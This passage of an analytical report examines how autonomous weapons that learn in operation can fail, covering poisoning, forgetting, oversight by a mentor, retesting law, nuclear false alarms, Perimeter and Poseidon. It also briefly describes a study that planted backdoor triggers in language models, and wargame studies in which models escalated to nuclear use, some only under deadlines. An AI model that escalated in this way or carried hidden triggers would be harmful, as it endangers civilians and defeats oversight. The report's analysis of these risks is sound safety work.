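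People can step in before the mistakes happen, but this has worked only partly. For *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues had a person watch a program learn Atari games for about four hours and block any action that would cause what they had defined as a catastrophe. A second program then learned to imitate the person's blocks. It prevented all the simple catastrophes but only some of the more complex ones, where the first program found situations in which the second failed.

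#### Learning from its own labels

Nobody labels the objects a weapon meets in flight, so it may have to learn from its own guesses. If it mistakes a combine harvester for a tank and treats that guess as correct, it will adjust its parameters in a way that makes it more likely to classify harvesters as tanks. A strike may seem to confirm the guess, because a burning harvester and a burning tank both look like a destroyed target.

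*RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) tested image classifiers that adapted over a long period to unlabelled pictures with changing distortions, such as blur and noise. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that had not adapted at all, and the failures included methods designed to prevent such a collapse. Many of these methods do well at first, so a short trial could mislead a reviewer.

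#### Learning from the enemy

An enemy without access to the weapon's software can still control some of what the weapon's sensors detect. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) describes an attack that made an email filter useless by controlling 1% of the messages it learned from. In the worked example, a single object is already about 2% of the look-alikes the munition passes in one flight.

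The number of false examples may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues (2025) inserted documents containing a hidden trigger phrase into the training text of language models. About 250 documents were enough to make the models produce gibberish when the phrase appeared, whether a model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The largest models were not protected by having been trained on far more ordinary text. This experiment used text, and placing convincing objects in front of a moving sensor would be harder, although armies already build decoys in large numbers.

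#### Forgetting

New learning can overwrite old learning. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, taught a network to recognise the ten handwritten digits two at a time. In the hardest version of the task, the network then had to pick the right digit out of all ten. Without any protection against forgetting, it scored about 20%, because it recognised only the last two digits. A network that learned all ten together scored about 98%.

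Methods that kept rehearsing the earlier digits scored above 90%, so forgetting is partly preventable. But a weapon that spends a month over open country may encounter no ambulances, and unless it rehearses with stored pictures of them, it could forget how to recognise one. The danger is greatest for rare objects, which are also the hardest to cover in a test.

#### Copies that drift apart

If each copy of a weapon learns from its own flights, the copies soon become different from one another, and they may differ most in situations where nobody has tested them. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of a language model on the same data, randomly varying only the starting point and the order of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but on one type of unusual sentence their scores ranged from 0%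 to 66.2%. Weapons that learned from different flights would also have different training data, which is a further source of variation.

Copies of a weapon that have learned different things are less likely to all fail in the same way at once, which is one advantage of divergence. An army could keep its weapons alike by sharing what each one learns with all the others, but then a false example planted in front of one drone could affect the whole fleet.

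#### Changing what counts as a target

A weapon that learns which attacks help its side may also change what it tries to hit. Colijn and Podar imagine one that learns to favour supply routes and equipment, and over time starts to attack bridges and power plants that civilians depend on. It could correctly identify everything it struck, so a low misidentification rate would not reveal the problem. The scenario is hypothetical and requires a weapon that can extend its own target list, an ability that a designer can rule out.

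### Learning while asking for help

Existing mathematical guarantees probably don't solve the problem. Learning theory has many proofs that an algorithm's performance will approach that of the best available policy, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of these proofs assume that no single mistake is too harmful.

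In the standard setting, a learner meets a situation, chooses an action and then finds out which action was correct. Its regret is how much worse it has done in total than the best policy would have. The usual guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average regret per decision falls towards zero. If a learner makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, its error rate is 0.1%. That may be excellent for a program that selects advertisements, but a weapon with the same record would have made 1,000 wrong attacks. Theories in which actions have lasting effects usually assume that the learner can undo them or that someone resets it after each attempt.

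Plaut and colleagues change the measure. Each decision has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that decision if none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. A payoff of 0.999 looks safe, but over 1,000 decisions it leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The learner never sees the payoffs. It can only ask a mentor, who shows it what he would do in that situation. The new definition is:

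Regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − learner's chance of avoiding it

The aim is for this total, not just the average, to fall to zero as the number of decisions grows. The share of decisions on which the learner asks for help should also fall to zero, so that the learner gradually becomes self-sufficient.

The learner needs to apply the mentor's answers to situations it did not ask about. This relies on an assumption called local generalisation, which is that if the mentor approved an action in a similar situation, the same action is almost as safe in the present one. Formally, the loss from using the answer given for the similar situation is at most a constant K times the distance between the two situations.

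#### Why asking is not enough on its own

The first result is that, even with this assumption, there are cases where a learner that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the range of possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer about one section doesn't help the learner with the others. With K set to 1, an example might have a million decisions, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections. The learner can ask about at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in the other 9,000 or more, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, and together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

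#### What makes it possible

The second result is that the learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in the set can produce every possible combination of answers. If this number is finite, the proof works as long as an opponent can choose only a range from which the learner's situations are drawn at random. If the set also has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition, the opponent may choose each situation exactly.

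The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and usually picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Sometimes, at random, it asks the mentor what to do instead and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with him, which keeps the number of mistakes small. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not shown it in a similar enough situation. Any mistakes it makes without asking therefore happen in fairly familiar situations, where local generalisation limits the harm.

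How quickly this works depends on how many features describe a situation. With n features and T decisions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For one feature and a million decisions, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions, or questions on 10% of the decisions. For ten features, they give a regret of 0.52 and questions on 72% of the decisions. Reaching a regret of 0.01 with ten features would take 10^42 decisions. These are upper bounds, so an actual learner might do much better, but the bounds are too loose to certify a weapon.

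### Which assumptions a battlefield breaks

Plaut and colleagues list autonomous weapons with a human operator as one possible use of a designated supervisor. Their proof assumes that this supervisor, whom they call a mentor, answers every question before the learner acts. Jamming can prevent the operator from answering, and if the weapon then attacks anyway, the proof no longer applies.

The guarantee also only compares the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, a learner that matches him is no safer. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses for which no such mentor exists. An operator who supervises 20 drones, or who has come to approve whatever the computer proposes, does not meet this standard. The mentor in the proof also follows one fixed policy, but commanders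 change the rules of engagement and officers differ in how they apply them.

Local generalisation may fail because some objects look alike but require opposite decisions. An ambulance and an army truck may share the same chassis. If their only visible difference is a red cross and mud covers it, the sensor data will be almost identical, and the weapon could generalise from approval to attack the truck and attack the ambulance. The theory allows any description of situations that distinguishes the two, but a sensor that cannot detect the difference cannot provide one. An enemy can deliberately make this problem worse by disguising vehicles.

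An adversary may also choose exactly what the weapon sees. If the policies have only a finite VC dimension, the proof does not cover this case. The stricter condition would allow it, but even very simple sets of policies can fail that condition, such as the set of all rules of the form "attack if the signal is stronger than x", where x is any number between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues have shown that their problem is solvable for some sets of this kind but have not settled the general case.

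Finally, the guarantee concerns what happens as the number of decisions grows without limit, and it becomes strong only after a great many of them. The munition in the example meets about 46 look-alikes before it attacks or runs out of fuel, so the guarantee offers little protection.

### The case for learning

A frozen model can also become unsafe, because it cannot adapt to changes during a war. If drivers began to fit their lorries with the metal cages that protect tanks from drones, a seeker that had learned to associate cages with tanks might mistake 5% of look-alikes for tanks instead of 1%. In the worked example, the chance of a wrong strike would rise from 37% to 90%. A model that could learn during flight to tell caged lorries from tanks would be safer than a frozen one.

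Adaptation without labels works in some conditions. In *Tent*, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave an image classifier photographs with blur, noise, snow and other distortions, and let it adjust a small set of its parameters as it went to make its answers more confident. Its error rate fell from about 60% to 44%. The same general approach collapsed in the longer trials by Press and colleagues, so whether adaptation helps a weapon may depend on how long it adapts and how often conditions change.

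The other argument for letting weapons learn during operation is speed. If an enemy changes its decoys every few days and an army needs six weeks to test each update, the army's weapons will always be out of date. Colijn and Podar warn about both outdated models and models that adapt themselves, and conclude that people cannot reliably control such weapons. They do not show which danger is greater for a particular weapon.

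A weapon that meets new conditions can also stop attacking, instead of learning or carrying on unchanged. In an earlier example, a seeker's error rate rose to 10% in bad weather. If the weather turned halfway through the munition's flight, a frozen seeker that kept attacking would have a 92% chance of a wrong strike. One that learned well enough to keep its error rate to 3% in the bad weather would have a 60% chance. A frozen seeker that detected the change and stopped attacking would have a 21% chance. It would miss any targets in the second half of the flight, but a commander worried about catastrophe would often accept that. Detecting unfamiliar conditions is difficult, but it is a narrower task than learning to fight in them.

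### Compromises

#### Updating between missions

Updating the model between missions keeps most of the benefit of learning and lets people check the labels and remove suspicious examples. They can also compare the new version with the old one to find tasks on which the model has become worse, which engineers call regression testing.

The difficulty is the amount of testing. To put an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for each of 20 kinds of protected object, the army needs about 6,000 error-free trials of every version, or 312,000 a year with weekly updates. Engineers can run many of these trials on recorded sensor data with little effort, but old recordings contain no new decoys, and using them repeatedly may produce a model that fits the recordings better than the battlefield.

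The US Department of Defense (2025) notes in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems that rapid changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests, and it recommends involving testers early in development. David Beyrodt, a test design director, wrote in his slides *Test Design Policies and Practices* (2023) that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". He planned instead to test the capability that the developers deliver, then include regression tests of the AI in later rounds. If testers cannot keep up with frequent updates made on the ground, they will not be able to keep up with a weapon that changes during flight.

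An army also has to decide what to do while it waits for the update. In the example with the caged lorries, if no real targets were present, 20 launches of the outdated munition would produce about 18 wrong strikes. Suspending launches, or limiting the weapon to places with few lorries, would prevent most of these strikes. Updating between missions is therefore safe only if someone has the authority to suspend use of the old version.

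#### Learning only navigation

Designers could freeze the part of the model that chooses targets and let the weapon learn only how to fly. It might learn to correct for wind, or to find its way when an enemy jams satellite signals. Learning could then no longer directly raise the misidentification rate.

But a navigation error can still kill, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. It can also take the weapon somewhere with far more look-alikes. In the worked example, a weapon that may attack only in 25 km² of open country has a 0.25% chance of a wrong strike. If it drifts over a town and searches an area of the same size with the same seeker, the chance is 22%. A weapon that learns to navigate therefore needs a separate, frozen check on its position, and it should not attack when that check fails.

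#### Fixed bounds on what may change

The simplest bounds restrict the area, time and types of target, and the learning component should be unable to change them. Limiting how far the model's parameters can move is less useful, because a small change in parameters can sometimes change the model's behaviour a lot.

A stronger rule is to let learning prevent attacks but never add new ones. The weapon carries one frozen model and one that keeps learning, and it attacks only if both identify the object as a target. Under the same conditions, it can't misidentify more look-alikes than the frozen model would alone, so the chance of a wrong strike in the worked example stays at or below 37%, however badly the learning goes.

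The drawbacks of this rule are that the weapon cannot learn to attack a new type of target and that an enemy could teach it to ignore real ones. As with camouflage, missing real targets also makes a single-use munition more likely to strike the wrong thing. With one real target per 1,000 km², the chance of a wrong strike would rise from about 10% towards 37% if the learning model rejected more and more real targets.

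Periodically resetting the model to its original state is another way to contain bad learning. Press and colleagues found that this simple method did as well as, or better than, the more elaborate ones in their experiments. If the 12-hour drone whose error rate rises by one percentage point every 2.5 hours reset itself every hour, it would make about 2.7 wrong strikes on average instead of 7.5. That is still slightly worse than a frozen drone, so resets limit the harm from bad learning but don't make the learning worthwhile.

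A weapon can also get help from an operator without learning anything. It could attack familiar targets alone and send unfamiliar ones to the operator, which is half of the algorithm that Plaut and colleagues propose. The operator's answers could go into the next tested update. A second model, unable to fire, could learn during the flight, and engineers could later compare its choices with the frozen model's. Both methods are somewhat slower, but they let an army gather evidence on whether learning helps before any attack depends on it.

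### When a changed model needs new tests and a new legal review

The American directive on autonomous weapons has a retesting rule that applies to any change made after the first round of operational tests, though it does not mention machine learning by name. Engineers must check, with automated tools where feasible, that the change has not weakened critical safety features. The tests must also identify any new "operating state" (the variables that describe the weapon's status). The Department of Defense's director of operational testing can order further tests of each new state, and some changes may require new tests of the whole weapon.

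According to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), the requirement to retest a weapon after changes covers changes that result from machine learning. A weapon that learned during operation would therefore need a new test after each change, which is impossible in flight. A manufacturer might answer that its engineers had tested the learning process and the range of states it could reach. This could work for a tracker that adjusts a few numbers within fixed limits. For a large model that can change in millions of ways, nobody knows how to list the states in advance, let alone test them.

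The Department of Defense (2024) procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems also cover systems the department acquires outside the normal process, so buying a weapon quickly does not exempt it from operational tests.

Retesting is separate from a second approval by senior officials. The directive requires a second approval if a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from the approved version's that they fall outside the original approval. This leaves room for argument about a model that changes a little every day. Each change may be minor, but after 100 of them the weapon could be very different from the one the officials approved. It is therefore more sensible to compare the weapon with the approved version than with the previous day's.

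The directive also requires a legal review of both new weapons and intended modifications. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions similarly obliges many other countries to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The ICRC's 2006 guide to such reviews extends them to weapons that a state modifies after approval. Lawyers cannot judge a modified weapon from a list of changed parameters, so the review depends on what the new tests show about the weapon's ability to tell civilians from targets.

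The table gives one reasonable way to apply these rules. It is stricter than the directive's wording in some places, because retraining can have unintended effects.

| Change | New tests | New legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more pictures of the same targets | Regression tests, plus fresh trials with protected objects | A short check that the earlier findings still hold |
| A new type of target or a new kind of terrain | Full tests with those targets or in that terrain | Yes |
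| New navigation software | Tests of the limits on area and time | If it affects where the weapon may attack |
| Switching on learning during operation | Tests of everything the learning is able to change | Yes, and refusal if the tests cannot cover it |

Pressure to approve weapons faster makes the first row the most contested. In September 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use "unless a material change creates new risk". Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in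 November.

There is a good argument for haste, because troops without a working defence against drones may die while they wait for paperwork. But the rule works only if someone can tell whether a change is material before repeating the review, and engineers often cannot tell this about a retrained model until they have run the tests. An army could meet the deadline and still be careful if it treated every retraining of the targeting model as material until regression tests showed otherwise.

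The White House ordered that the directive be updated by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The same order bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The retesting rule described here is from the directive's January 2023 edition, so a reviewer should check whether a later edition has replaced it.

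## Nuclear weapons in warning, launch and delivery

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a tank, a small explosive charge may kill everyone on the bus, while a nuclear warhead could destroy a city and start a nuclear war. Software that doesn't steer any weapon could also help start such a war by reporting an attack that is not happening. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the software is used in warning, launch or delivery.

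| Where the software works | What an error would be | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning and advice | It reports an attack that is not happening, or recommends a needless strike | Duty officers, then the leaders who would have to order a launch |
| The launch decision | It starts a launch, or hands over the authority to order one, when there has been no attack | Whoever can switch it off, and an officer in the launch chain if the design includes one |
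| The delivery vehicle | A weapon that someone launched on purpose strikes the wrong place, or strikes after the war has ended | Probably nobody, unless the vehicle can receive a recall order |

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

During the Cold War, both superpowers prepared to launch their missiles on warning, that is, after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. Records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, show that the United States included this option in its nuclear war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Under such a plan, a fault in the warning system could start a war that neither side wanted.

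On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The same warning appeared at four command centres, so it did not look like a local fault, as Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command aircraft took off, according to Kimball (2019).

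According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer system. Test data had got into the live system, which automatically sent the warning on to the other centres. The four screens agreed because they all showed the same error. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alarm, by most accounts within six to eight minutes.

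The computers reported another attack early on 3 June 1980. This time the cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command centres. The equipment constantly sent test messages with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

The same fault returned three days later. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that afternoon, reported that the information was almost identical to that of 3 June. Officers had called a threat assessment conference the first time but did not call one this time. Some bomber crews still ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Both alarms lasted only minutes.

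One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a call about a Soviet attack, and he was about to telephone the president when he learned that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball puts it on 3 June 1980 and says 2,200 missiles were reported. The faulty chip could have produced that number, so the later date seems more likely.

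The GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found problems well beyond the chip and blamed them on poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to the job. In 1985, GAO officials told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The chip cost 46 cents, but the whole repair, including new test procedures and facilities, cost over $16 million.

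The Soviet case of 26 September 1983 is less well documented, and most details come from later interviews with the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he was not certain. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had still detected nothing after about 15 minutes. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

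### What the alarms show about human checks

People caught the error each time, partly by checking evidence that did not come from the faulty component. They used raw sensor data in 1979 and radar in 1983. A computer could also follow a rule that two independent sensors must agree, which would have prevented a launch in all of these cases. The alarms are therefore stronger evidence for the value of independent sensors than for the value of human judgement.

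Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles is better evidence for the value of human judgement, because he drew on a general idea of how wars start. A programmer could have written that idea into a rule too, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. Petrov's reasoning could also have been wrong, since an enemy might fire a few missiles first to destroy command centres.

A commander who doubts a warning of nuclear attack in peacetime will usually be right. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is 1 in a million, and the warning system gives a serious false alarm once every 500 days. Even if the system never misses an attack, only about 1 alarm in 2,000 will be real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 1,000 per day, and 1 alarm in 3 would be real. Officers who had learned from years of false alarms to wait would be under far more pressure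 to act.

They would also have very little time. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, once took a call reporting that a submarine had launched a missile off the coast of Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that this false alarm made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, was more confident. In a 1980 memo described by Time, he told Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give misleading indications, but that there was no chance anyone would take an "irretrievable" action because of them. Launching a missile is irretrievable in a way that starting a bomber's engines is not. But Brown was describing how the procedures should work, and a handful of alarms is not enough evidence that they always would.

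None of the four alarms led to a launch, so the 95% upper bound on the chance that such an alarm leads to one is 53%. Even 100 alarms without a launch would leave an upper bound of 3%. The calculation assumes the alarms were independent, but the two in June 1980 had the same cause, and the officers had already seen the first when the second came.

The sample is also biased, because a false alarm that led to all-out nuclear war might leave nobody to study it. Similarly, Kenneth Payne of King's College London suggests in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that the taboo on using nuclear weapons may look strong only because every crisis we can study ended without nuclear use.

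The false alarms show that warning systems can fail in very different ways. Their causes included test data, the failure of a cheap chip, and sunlight on clouds, so fixing one fault does little to prevent the next.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

A government that expects to lose its leaders and missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire as soon as it receives a warning. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even after such a strike. The presenter of a KPBS (2009) broadcast dated the system to 1984.

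Perimeter used command missiles, which carried no warheads but would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. Former Soviet officials broadly agree that people could launch the command missiles, but disagree about whether sensors could also launch them.

Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a fully automatic system in a December 1992 interview (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). He said that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command missiles, so nobody would need to push a button. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and would be activated only in a crisis.

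Viktor Surikov, who said that he and his subordinates had designed the trigger, contradicted this nine months later. He told Hines and colleagues that two senior officials had approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had then rejected it on Korobushin's own advice, so it "was never realized".

General Andrian Danilevich also said that the Soviet Union had stopped developing automatic systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that several other interviewees said the automatic trigger had gone into service, for use only in crises. The interviewers wrote their summaries of Korobushin and Surikov from notes, so the summaries may contain misunderstandings, and no published document establishes which account is correct.

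A third version puts a person at the end of an otherwise automatic process. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces. In this account, a senior official switches Perimeter on during a crisis, and the system looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it finds them and cannot communicate with the General Staff, the military high command, it gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, stresses that this could leave the decision to a single person.

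In all three versions, people control whether the system is on, or whether it exists. The versions differ on whether anyone could stop a launch after the sensors had responded.

ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* quotes Thompson as saying that the system is still in place but on lower alert. Warrior Maven, a military news site, reports that Viktor Yesin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, later told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter still worked and that Russia had improved it. Neither claim has independent confirmation, and neither man described what the person in the bunker now does.

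### Whether an automatic reply could calm a crisis

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because if leaders are sure that their country will retaliate even if they die, they can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

By Korobushin's figures, Soviet leaders would otherwise have very little time. Soviet satellites could detect an American missile launch about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar picked up the missiles, with about 14 minutes left. If the leaders then took ten minutes to decide, less than three minutes would remain after the 13 seconds needed to send the order and the 60 seconds needed to ready the Soviet missiles. Leaders who could safely wait for the first explosion would not have to decide based on warnings on a screen.

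Suppose a serious false warning comes once every five years, and leaders under pressure launch after 1 in 1,000 of them. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 1 in 5,000 per year. If Perimeter lets leaders wait, so that they launch after only 1 in 10,000 false warnings, the chance falls to 1 in 50,000 per year. Under these assumptions, Perimeter reduces the overall risk of a mistaken launch only if it adds less than about a 1 in 5,600 chance per year of starting one itself.

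If officials switch it on in a crisis once every ten years, it must make no more than one such mistake in about 560 activations. By the formula for clean trials, engineers would need about 1,700 error-free activations under realistic conditions to show that it meets this standard. No country will ever have that much experience of nuclear crises, so although the benefit may be real, nobody can show that it exceeds the risk.

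Critics can also point out that the system is on only when a mistake is most likely to have terrible results. An accident with the country's own nuclear weapons could produce light, radiation and pressure while a cyber-attack or power failure cut the link to the General Staff. Korobushin's answer about earthquakes does not cover what would happen if one struck during a crisis.

A person in the bunker might prevent such an error, but he would have almost no way to check for one. Thompson describes an officer who is cut off underground, surrounded by signs that the enemy has destroyed his country, and trained to follow a checklist. Such an officer would have much less independent evidence than Petrov had. Yarynich said he could not tell whether he would push the button.

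The system can calm its owners even if the enemy doesn't know about it, but it can't deter an attack if it is secret. Submarines with nuclear missiles are a safer way to guarantee retaliation, because they are hard to find and their crews could survive a first strike without a machine having to infer that one had taken place. Surikov said that Soviet leaders doubted whether their forces could survive an attack and still retaliate, which explains why they wanted an additional guarantee. A country with dependable submarines has less need for a system like Perimeter.

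### Poseidon compared with a ballistic missile

A person can order a launch and still leave much to the weapon. The clearest example is Poseidon, a large, nuclear-powered Russian torpedo with a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018. A month earlier, the US Defense Department had listed an "undersea autonomous torpedo" among Russia's new nuclear weapons.

American official documents support the existence of Russia's Poseidon programme, but most figures for its performance are Russian claims or estimates. Russian sources have claimed a range of about 10,000 km, a depth of about 1,000 metres and a speed well above that of ordinary submarines. Reported yields for the warhead range from 2 to 100 megatons, and many analysts doubt the higher figure. In October 2025, Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its reactor had then run for some time.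 Russia published no data that outsiders could use to check the test.

At an assumed 100 km/h, the torpedo would take 100 hours to travel 10,000 km, compared with about half an hour for an intercontinental ballistic missile. In that time, the two sides could agree on a ceasefire or discover that the warning that prompted the launch was false. Recalling the torpedo would be difficult because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Even very low frequencies reach only tens of metres down, so a deep-running torpedo would have to rise or trail an antenna to receive an order. An enemy might then find it more easily, which gives its designers a reason not to have it receive orders after launch.

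Navigation errors can also build up over a long journey. If a vehicle's estimate of its position drifts by 0.5% of the distance travelled, it could be 50 km off course after 10,000 km. A vehicle carrying a warhead of several megatons could then destroy a different city from the one targeted.

Poseidon's freedom of action depends on its targets, which nobody outside Russia can verify. In 2018, Putin said it could attack coastal facilities and aircraft carrier groups. A harbour does not move, so a Poseidon sent to one would travel far but have only one permitted target. A carrier group can travel well over 1,000 km in a day, so a Poseidon sent against one would have to search for it, or at least recognise it among other ships. It would then have the freedom of a loitering munition while carrying a nuclear warhead.

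The worked example shows that a nuclear weapon with any real freedom to search can't pass the test that a conventional one might. Suppose an army will accept a 1 in a million chance that a nuclear weapon attacks a look-alike. With one look-alike per 100 km² and a misidentification rate of 1%, the weapon could search only 0.01 km², a square 100 metres on each side. To search the full 4,625 km², it would need a misidentification rate of about 1 in 46 million, and demonstrating that rate would take nearly 140 million trials without an error.

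A ballistic missile flies to a target that its crew or commanders load before launch, and does not search for one. Its engines burn for a few minutes, and the warhead then coasts towards the target. The missile can still malfunction or carry the wrong coordinates, and nobody can call it back, but it cannot misidentify a cruise ship as an aircraft carrier. People therefore have to make almost all of the judgements before launch. A crewed bomber differs because its commanders can recall it and its crew can question the order.

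Russia could defend Poseidon with much the same argument as for Perimeter. A weapon that takes days to arrive is a poor choice for a surprise attack on missile silos, and Russian leaders may be less anxious to fire early if missile defences cannot stop their retaliation. But missile submarines offer most of this assurance too, and their crews can still receive an order not to fire.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

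No government has said it will let a language model launch nuclear weapons. Models could more plausibly summarise intelligence or draft options for the people who decide. Several researchers have tested what the models recommend.

In an early study, five models controlled countries in a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden and sometimes nuclear escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it. Two studies from 2026 used newer models and recorded much more detail.

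#### Payne's crisis games

Payne had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions were described only in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

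In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or went beyond a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

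No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. A tester who saw only the open-ended games would have judged it restrained.

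The two cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out war are less clear. Payne writes in his main text that the model chose lesser steps and that the accident rule raised both to the maximum, but in some footnotes he writes that it chose all-out war. The discrepancy affects whether these cases are evidence about accidents or about the model's judgement. In both accounts, GPT-5.2 had already escalated close to the maximum.

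#### A test with 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions instead of games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

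In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were far more common. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

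The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of them (42% for DeepSeek) a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked once would see a single recommendation with a reason attached, and would have no sign that asking again might produce a different answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often.

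The share of nuclear options also varied by country, averaging 31% across all the models when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. An earlier study described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States, although it did not measure nuclear options alone. Jensen and colleagues warn that such differences need not be bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies. For example, when the models could explain an alternative answer, some cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

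Sentences that called the crisis a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share of nuclear options for three of the eight models. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

#### Why the two results differ

The number of turns in a game explains much of the gap between nuclear use in 95% of Payne's games and in under 2% of answers. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per decision. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the models, from opponents provoking each other or from the way the games were set up.

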